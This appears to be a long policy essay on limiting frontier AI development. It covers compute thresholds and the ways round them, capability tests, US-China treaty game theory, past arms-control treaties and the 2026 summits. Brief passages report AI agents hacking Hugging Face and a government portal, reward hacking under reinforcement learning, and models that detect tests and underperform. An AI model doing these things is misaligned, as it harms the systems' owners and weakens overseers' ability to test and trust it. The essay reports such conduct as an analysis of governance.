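Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much computation most frontier models took to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), then reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. This figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Public estimates had usually been too high.

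Anthropic had not expected this. In March 2025 it told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 FLOP but that future models would be much bigger, as Willison (2025) reports. OpenAI also found cheaper ways to improve its models than making them larger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

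Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if companies use most of their research chips for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024. A limit on the total number of chips would then slow research that a limit on final training runs would not cover.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure really bad news for treaties that rely on counting computation. Plan A would publish every new algorithm on the assumption that only monitored datacentres had enough chips to use it. But the 1.5 per cent of chips that its authors expect inspectors to miss could do 10^26 FLOP in about eight days, which now looks like enough for most of a leading company's models.

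Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the most capable models may still need more computation. Kaplan said only "most", which allows for exceptions such as Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. There is some evidence that size still matters for the most capable models. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Limits on chips therefore still affect who is at the frontier, but they do much less to prevent somebody from reproducing last year's frontier.

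#### Thresholds already in law

The Californian and New York laws both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is probably still covered because of its largest models, but a company whose best models only matched Anthropic's mid-sized ones could stay outside both laws. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will keep working for longer. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which the two states' definitions do not allow.

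A law can apply to the right company without requiring it to report a hack by its AI agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force, and that California said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident.

### Ways round a training limit

A developer who cannot make a training run bigger has other options. Two rules of thumb help to compare them:

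operations to train a model ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

operations to run it ≈ 2 × weights × tokens

The weights here are those the model uses for each token, which in many designs are a small part of the total. Training takes three times as many operations per token as running the model, because of the backward pass.

#### More computation at inference

A model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. Caputo (2025) warned early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that laws assumed capability came from larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to reasoning at inference.

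MIRI's draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP but sets no such limit on running existing models. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token could produce 12.5 trillion tokens with 10^24 operations. Ten thousand H100s could do this in about 2.3 days if each managed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the training examples. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Since August, Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development.

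Inference can undermine the limits on training, because AI agents that find better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train the next dangerous model, which then falls under the threshold sooner. The AI Futures Project's quotas, and its rule that companies may use only older models for research, address this problem directly.

#### Reinforcement learning on existing models

The size of this effect is now easier to measure because companies have published the pretraining loss of their models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not change this loss. The table uses figures from Kaplan's essay, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

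| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning and reasoned for longer before answering. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 is 0.74 units above GPT-4o, while the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. The extra reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were therefore worth about 16 months of progress.

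MIRI's draft addresses this by banning more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model. That limit is small by frontier standards, about a fortieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. But it would still let a developer train a model that uses 40 billion weights on about 400 billion tokens, or fewer if the model had to generate its own practice attempts. The rule should prevent another jump as large as the one to o3 if that jump needs frontier-scale computation, but a developer could still make a model much better at one dangerous skill.

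Restricting pretraining alone could also make models less safe. Kaplan warns that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed practice tasks can teach a model to chase a high score by any means. Anthropic's larger models behaved somewhat better in its automated tests, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because models have also become better at recognising tests.

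#### Distillation

Copying a stronger model's answers takes very little computation. Suppose a model with ten billion weights learns from 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each. That comes to

6 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

or about eight hours on 16 H100s. It is a fortieth of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval, and no plausible threshold could be low enough to prevent it.

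Distillation requires a more capable model to copy from, though, and under a halt nobody would be training better ones. It would spread existing capabilities to smaller models without adding much at the frontier. It matters more under an agreement that only slows development, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs of each new one (the Institute for Progress thinks distillation already halves China's lag). A threshold on computation cannot prevent this, so companies would have to limit who uses their models and watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

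#### Training across distant sites

A model with 100 billion weights needs a 200-gigabyte update, which takes 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If distant chips exchanged an update after every ten-second training step, training would be about 160 times slower. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that groups of chips can work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which cut communication about 500-fold in their tests. Five hundred steps take 83 minutes, so the same connection would be fast enough.

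The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train a model with ten billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The training run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval under MIRI's draft, but this is far less than frontier models use.

How much this helps a cheat depends on the limit. If joining the sites caused no losses, four clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, whereas 10^26 would take about 400 clusters. Four sites are easy to organise in secret, but with 400 somebody is likely to reveal it. MIRI's rules against linking clusters, and against research on how to do it, are therefore hard to enforce when only four sites are involved. Inside declared facilities, the links that Scher and Thiergart propose would be too slow even for these occasional exchanges.

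#### Ordinary processors

Some critics expect cheats to turn to gaming computers or ordinary servers, which no register of AI chips would include. MIRI estimates that an H100 has the computing power of three to ten consumer PCs. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year would then take roughly 200 to 600 PCs, and reaching 10^26 would take 20,000 to 60,000. The real numbers would be higher, because PCs have less memory and slower connections.

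Servers without graphics processors are much worse. If each did a hundredth of an H100's work, 50,000 of them would equal 500 H100s. They would need 46 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost 13 years to reach 10^26, and they would use far more electricity than AI chips doing the same work. Developers could therefore realistically use ordinary processors to get round a low limit, but would struggle to reach today's frontier with them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's includes export controls on chips that are not made for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether someone could use ordinary chips to break an agreement, but suggest that external sensors might check chips that lack built-in security features.

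### Lowering the threshold or limiting the chips

The simplest solution is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within 2.6 years. Inspectors who at first looked for sites with 10,000 chips would then have to find sites with 100, which look like ordinary buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They find that the search for hidden chips fails first. Monitoring declared chips still works at low thresholds because inspectors check each chip individually, though the cost rises as more owners become able to break the rules. Tracking new chips also still works. A secret chip factory would become more feasible if cheats could use simpler chips, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the datacentre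 it supplied.

This is a strong reason to register small clusters before the threshold covers them. A government that records a 100-chip cluster today will not have to look for it when the threshold falls. If the government waits, the owner may by then have a reason to hide the chips.

A limit on the total number of chips would attack the problem differently. The world's AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms make each operation roughly six times as useful, so together they multiply effective computation by about 15. If governments stopped the stock from growing, the sixfold gain would remain:

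log 6 ÷ log 15 = 0.66

Growth would continue at two-thirds of its present rate. But if the shortage of chips for experiments also halved the pace of algorithmic progress, growth would fall to one-third. How much a cap achieves therefore depends on whether Kaplan is right that research needs large amounts of compute. The speedrun is weak evidence against his view, since its volunteers made rapid progress with eight chips. However, a trick that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one.

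A cap on chip production would be relatively easy to check, because inspectors could count output at a few factories without knowing what anyone computed. But it would be blunt, because companies that only want to serve more customers would also get no additional chips.

### Measuring capability directly

A rule could instead limit what a model can do, however little computation its training took. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed one version in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, or by perplexity, the same measure on a different scale. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring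 their models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss does not weaken when pretraining becomes more efficient. Its main weakness is that it misses progress made after pretraining. According to the table of OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly all of the company's progress. He adds that the measure depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Inspectors would need their own secret text, a way to correct for these differences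 and access to each model before reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would rather test finished models. The index in the table builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, which assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and gives 50 per cent when C equals D. Because easy and hard tests share one scale, regulators could replace a test that every model passes without moving the limit.

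A single overall score cannot describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test using images. A company could stay under a limit on overall capability with a model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at most other things. Kaplan therefore also wants tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors, records of how much AI speeds up research, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor.

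All of this requires inspectors to have access to the model and enough skill to bring out its full abilities, even though the model may detect the test and deliberately underperform. It also requires someone to stop training in time. California's proposals of November 2026 would have independent testers examine models at every stage of training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). But nobody can test a model they do not know about, so a treaty based on capabilities would still have to control chips, mainly to make sure that developers brought their models to be tested.

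### Limiting the research

The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress directly. California's proposals would also give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has begun to publish figures that such a cap could use. One is the share of research that Claude leads. Another is the share of the company's compute for AI research and development that goes to safety, which was 6 per cent in one week of July 2026. A regulator could set a maximum for the first figure and a minimum for the second, although inspectors would have to decide what counts as "leading" a project and which experiments are about safety.

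Research by AI agents is probably easier to police than research by people. Thousands of agents need a lot of chips, and the datacentre can log everything they write. Inspectors who already rerun samples of a facility's work could also read samples of it, though this would reduce commercial secrecy. Restricting research by agents would also target the part of research that seems to be accelerating fastest.

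Human researchers leave fewer traces than AI agents do. The speedrun's volunteers needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Inspectors cannot detect such work by counting chips, so MIRI's proposed research ban relies on watching people. An agreement meant to last only a few years could let people continue their research, restrict what AI agents may research, and lower its computation thresholds every few months to allow for the progress people make.

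## Whether rival states would agree and comply

The United States and China would have to sign any of these agreements and then comply for years while each suspected the other of cheating. Whether they would depends on what each expects to gain by racing and how much it trusts the other to hold back.

### A game between two states

Suppose two countries must each either race to build more capable AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the payoffs to one of them under three beliefs about what winning would bring. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

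| | Winning is a prize | Winning is dangerous | Winning kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Race | Hold back if the rival is more than 50% likely to | Hold back if there is any chance that the rival will |

The first column is the prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and if its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both countries race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

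In the second column the winner might lose control of what it has built, so racing alone pays only 2. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back pays 3*q* on average and racing pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if

3*q* > 1 + *q*

which is true when *q* is above one half. A government with these beliefs wants to keep a treaty but fears being the only one to do so. Inspections can help by making it more confident in its rival.

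Inspections can work in the first column too, but only if a country loses something when it is caught cheating. Suppose one country cheats while the other complies, and inspectors discover this with probability *d*. If they do, the other country starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating then yields an expected 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, while complying yields 3, so complying is better if *d* is above one third. That threshold is fairly low, but the discovery has to come early enough for the other country to catch up.

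Yudkowsky holds the view in the third column, that nobody gains by racing and a government should hold back even if it barely trusts its rival. But a government cannot make its rival share its beliefs. If American leaders held the view in the third column and Chinese leaders held the view in the first, China would race unless inspectors were likely to catch it.

A country that is ahead has less reason to agree. If the United States held the beliefs in the second column but expected to win even against a China that was racing, racing would have a payoff of 2 for it whatever China did. It would then hold back only if China were more than two-thirds likely to do the same. According to the article in War on the Rocks, a leader will likewise refuse monitoring if it thinks its lead will be decisive, and verification cannot give rivals a shared interest in restraint if they have none. The article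 argues that rivals might accept a duty to declare large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last and both feared having to respond in a hurry to a surprise.

### The argument that international law will fail too

A critic who replied to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong thinks international law cannot prevent extinction from AI. The critic suspects that everyone would lose an AI race, but argues that governments act on the payoffs they perceive. Soviet and American leaders both expected a nuclear war to ruin them, and research on nuclear winter by Carl Sagan and others strengthened that fear. In the critic's view, leaders think the winner of an AI race would take everything. Experts disagree about the danger, and conclusive evidence may come too late.

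The critic also argues that powerful countries ignore agreements when it suits them and often retreat from their own threats, and that developers will find ways to train models without the best chips. Worst of all, the critic says, a flawed treaty would stop the most careful AI company while a secret programme in a dictatorship carried on.

Several people replied that leaders' beliefs can change. One pointed out that security officials mostly think of AI as a source of autonomous weapons and surveillance, and have not yet considered that it might replace humanity. Persuading them would be a step towards a treaty. Another thought that most people readily accept that machines far cleverer than humans would be dangerous, but doubt that anybody will build them. This person thought mass unemployment could change their minds. The critic had also cited the weak response to climate change, but a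 third person noted that climate scientists do not predict human extinction.

Some replies were more pessimistic. One commenter expected no AI equivalent of SALT, the Soviet-American talks on limiting nuclear missiles, because nuclear weapons cost money to maintain whereas advanced AI would make a lot of it. This difference is serious because it means holding back may be worth less than 3 to each side, particularly under a halt. Plan A partly avoids the problem by letting both economies grow quickly. Another commenter thought the main obstacle was a small group of people in the American government and AI companies who had already decided to race and win.

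The claim that a flawed treaty is worse than none depends on how bad it would be to lose. In the first two columns, a country that keeps a treaty gets 3*q* on average, while an open race pays 1, so even a doubtful treaty is better if the rival is more than one-third likely to comply. But the critic fears that a dictator with a superintelligence could inflict something worse than death. If that outcome counts as −10 instead of 0, the treaty is worthwhile only if

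3*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > 1

or when *q* is above about 85 per cent. So someone who fears a dictator's victory that much should insist on much stronger inspections than someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

If China cheated successfully from the start, a treaty could not rely on the American lead to buy much time. The estimates discussed earlier suggest that China is about seven months to a year behind. That lag is too short to support one commenter's reply to this objection, which was that even a flawed treaty would buy at least a decade because China would need that long to catch up if the United States stopped.

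### What happened to earlier treaties

#### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. Later that year the two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

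War on the Rocks calls both numbers political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, but the difference between them could still have mattered. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests. Three inspections at random sites would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. In the first column of the table, a cheat is deterred only if the chance of being caught is more than one-third, so seven inspections would be enough but three would not.

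Negotiators on AI may settle for whatever is easiest to check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1963 test ban. A treaty would probably cover large training runs in declared datacentres. MIRI's proposed ban on research would be an obvious thing to leave out, because checking it would involve interviewing scientists. Some of the danger would remain, as it did after 1963, when both countries moved their nuclear tests underground.

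#### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. One critic concludes that the treaty deterred only countries that did not want a bomb very much. A commenter replied that a very determined country had needed 21 years to test one, so the treaty must have had some effect.

The treaty was not responsible for all of that delay, because North Korea was poor and the engineering was hard. But in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium, which gave other governments 14 years' warning of the test. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production that lasted about eight years. Unlike North Korea, most of the treaty's members have never built a bomb, although many never wanted one.

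AI inspectors might not have that much time. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than eight months, so other governments would have to decide in advance how to respond if one were found.

#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, until the early 1990s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western intelligence agencies failed to detect it for most of that time.

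This is the critic's best example, but it mainly counts against treaties without inspections, because the convention has never had a standing system for checking compliance. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, cited in War on the Rocks, explain that missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors would also see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Negotiations on an inspection system failed partly for that reason, and partly because of disputes over export controls and research on defences.

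Biopreparat is more worrying for the parts of an AI treaty that rely on people. If a state could keep a programme of that size secret for years, it could probably hide a few hundred AI researchers. Whistleblowers and journalists would also make cheating harder to conceal in the United States than in China. If both countries were subject to the same inspections, the United States could therefore be less sure of China's compliance than China was of American compliance. American negotiators would probably ask for more inspections to make up for this, as they did in 1963.

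#### The Budapest Memorandum

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The critic complains that the rest of the world responded by expressing concern and blocking the bank cards of Russians who were fleeing because they opposed the war. A commenter replies that Ukraine has received large amounts of weapons and money, and that other countries have not sent troops because Russia has nuclear weapons.

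The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, so it is poor evidence about treaties that do provide for enforcement. But it does show the danger of giving up something irreplaceable in return for a promise. Under MIRI's treaty, both countries would keep their chips, so each could start racing again if the other cheated. A country that had destroyed most of its chips and dismantled its fabs, as the drastic form of Plan A* suggests, would need years to start racing again.

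All four examples involve some kind of failure, but other treaties have done better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Those missiles were easy to count, and neither country thought that keeping them would win it the Cold War.

### How far chips resemble nuclear material

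Yudkowsky and his critic disagree about whether inspectors could control AI chips the way they control uranium and plutonium. Few places can make chips, as with nuclear material, but the way people use chips is more like how they use biological equipment.

| | Nuclear material | Biological agents | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where production happens | A small number of large plants | Many ordinary laboratories | A few enormous factories |
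| Permitted and forbidden uses | Reactor fuel usually needs much less enrichment than a bomb | The same equipment serves both | The same chips serve both |
| Amount needed to break the rules | Roughly constant | Very little, because organisms multiply | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Can the dangerous product be copied? | No | Yes | A trained model can |

The most important difference between plutonium and chips is in the amount needed. For decades the IAEA has treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls sixfold a year, the equivalent figure for chips would be out of date within months. A country also needs more plutonium for each extra bomb, but once it has trained a dangerous model it can copy the file.

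Chips have some advantages over bombs for inspectors. A bomb can sit in a bunker for years without using any power, but chips have to draw power to be useful. Chips also become obsolete, so a country that hid 10,000 today and could not buy more would have a smaller share of the world's computing power every year.

The critic's argument that Russia could train models on tens of thousands of ordinary servers is weaker, because 50,000 of them might match only about 500 H100s. That much computing power is a problem only for a low limit like MIRI's.

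### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and discussed AI each time. They agreed on ways to talk to each other, but not on any limit on training or chips.

#### Beijing in May

Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and agreed to begin talks between their governments on AI. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found few major new deals and expected future meetings to limit risks without resolving the main conflicts.

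In July, officials were planning for the United States and China to hold talks on AI in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. These would be the two countries' first talks on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

#### Washington in September

Before Xi arrived, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of significant AI incidents and be more open about them, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

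China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this seventh. According to Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* (2026), the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list still calls the dialogue the "AI Dialogue".

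The channel could be useful without slowing anyone's AI development. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, the way OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Beijing might think the American government was attacking it, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But China would have to believe the explanation, and the American government would give the same one if it had ordered the attack.

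#### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States announced its new limits on remote access to chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

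Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Officials had expected to work out the details of the incident channel that day, but what it would cover and how it would work remained unclear afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips. Trump had already rejected global rules in his remarks to the summit.

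The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

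Neither the US nor China has explained how their new understanding would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An outsider would struggle to distinguish an officer who had thought about a target from one who approved every target the computer suggested. But each country has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, so the understanding may hold without inspections.

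#### After Shenzhen

On 30 November the American government warned companies that six Chinese decrees issued since April had made China a riskier place to do business, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). It said that China could seize the assets of companies that obey American export controls, and that companies that investigate their supply chains are also at risk. China's commerce ministry replied that the decrees do not target any particular country and accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A treaty that tracked chips would require companies to investigate their supply chains, so China would have to guarantee that they could do so safely.

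Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. So far they have only begun to set up the channels between officials that MIRI includes in the second of its six stages. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in the Straits Times, thinks frequent summits are valuable if they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The incident channel will be an early test of whether they can build such institutions.

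### China's position and the United Nations

China has called for international rules more clearly than the United States has. Besides Xi's calls for human control, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly poorer countries at a conference in Shanghai. It also has experience regulating AI at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes its rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models, and says they have not dramatically slowed innovation.

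In his statements about human control, Xi has not offered to stop developing frontier AI, proposed a limit on training or invited foreign inspectors into Chinese datacentres. A country that is behind also has an interest in calling for rules that would restrain the country ahead. The best way to find out what China would accept is to make it a specific offer, which Trump has shown little interest in doing.

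Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), some said before the September summit that Washington wanted to discuss AI only because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each government can therefore read the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness or a trick. In the game, this lowers *q* on both sides, even if both would prefer to hold back together.

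The United Nations has concentrated on advice and discussion. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind governments, and neither covers military AI. The Security Council can impose binding rules, but the United States and China can each veto them.

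The panel could still help address the critic's complaint that experts disagree. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. That convention set no binding limits on emissions, so agreement among scientists may quickly lead to a weak treaty.

### Using trade restrictions to get a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will refuse any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States offer a deal that binds both countries and be ready to threaten "throttling" to get China to accept it.

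An earlier article in Lawfare helps to explain why China would refuse to stay second. It argued that the winner of an AI race might gain unassailable military dominance, and that the loser could face annihilation if war broke out. On that view, a treaty that kept China behind would offer it little more than losing the race would. Amodei's third step, which keeps export controls in place while both countries slow down, has this problem.

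Threatening restrictions makes refusing a deal worse for China, but it does not make a deal that keeps China behind any better. Suppose China values an open race at 1, a deal that keeps it behind at 0.5 and an equal deal at 3. Restrictions that cut the value of racing to 0.4 might force China to sign the unequal deal, but it would have a strong reason to cheat whenever it could. China would prefer the equal deal even without a threat, if it trusted the United States to comply. The threat would be most useful if China were stalling, perhaps because it expected to catch up soon.

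The United States could threaten to restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment or remote computing, but some of these threats would be more effective than others. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it wants to develop its own chips, so threatening to withhold them would achieve little. China still depends on foreign memory and chipmaking machines, and the recent rule on remote access suggests that its companies want American computing power. But a restriction is useful in a negotiation only if the United States is willing to lift it. Officials who see the controls as a way to stay ahead would want to keep them even after China signed an agreement.

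The recent trade war is a rough test of whether pressure can produce an agreement. The United States raised tariffs in April 2025, and China responded by raising its own and restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many American industries need. In October they made a truce in Busan, South Korea. Trump cut overall tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, while China promised to buy American soya beans and keep exporting rare earths. Pressure led to a bargain, but both countries had applied it and both had to make concessions.

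The truce between the United States and China has lasted more than a year but expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it again. Washington says China has not kept its promise to make rare earths easier to buy. Goldstein and Salib's threat could bring China into negotiations, but China could respond by cutting off rare earths again.

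## What could be done when a state breaks the rules

Governments may need to pressure a country to stay in an agreement as well as to join it. Their possible responses to a violation range from requesting an explanation to launching an air strike, and MIRI's draft treaty allows for nearly all of them.

### Demands for inspection

Suppose American satellites photograph a new building in western China with far more cooling than a warehouse needs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States would first tell China about its concern. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the building. If the United States were still suspicious, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The request would require "credible information", which could come from a satellite, an intelligence agency or a whistleblower.

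Once the Executive Council agreed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries would have to approve the inspectors, and neither would face more than 20 such visits a year.

Even if the council decided at once, the procedure would take about six days. In that time, 10,000 H100s could do 2.6 × 10^24 useful operations. That is less than 3 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the procedure is fast enough to interrupt a run of that size at such a site. But it is over twice MIRI's limit, so a run slightly above that limit could finish first. Although nobody could secretly move 10,000 chips in a day, an employee could carry a finished model out on a disk.

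China could also veto the inspection. That would look suspicious, but a country might refuse simply because the building belonged to its army.

### Loss of chips and cloud access

If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring or make the offender give up AI hardware. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines can also stop selling them on their own, as the United States now does through export controls. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* would go further against countries outside the treaty. It would normally bar them from buying AI chips, and they would need the agency's permission to buy any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. This would threaten their phone makers as well as their AI companies.

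Stopping chip sales works slowly. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a country that gets no new chips will have 40 per cent of its original share after one year and 16 per cent after two. It will fall behind in a race, but it can still use its old chips to break a fixed limit. Cutting off cloud access works much faster, because a datacentre's owner can lock out a customer within minutes. But a government that planned to cheat would probably avoid depending on chips in another country.

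Scher and colleagues suggest some stronger options that they left out of their draft. One is a mutual off-switch like Plan A's. Countries could also put important datacentres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

### Sanctions

The council could call for sanctions, but each government would decide whether to impose them. The draft lists trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

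Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no country could veto the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. European governments used this "snapback" in September 2025. Iran then stopped carrying out an inspection agreement it had reached earlier that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

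An AI treaty could copy the snapback, but sanctions may still fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Sanctions against China or the United States would hurt the countries imposing them much more than those against North Korea did. They could also take years to work, and a large hidden site could finish a frontier training run in that time.

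### Sabotage and military attack

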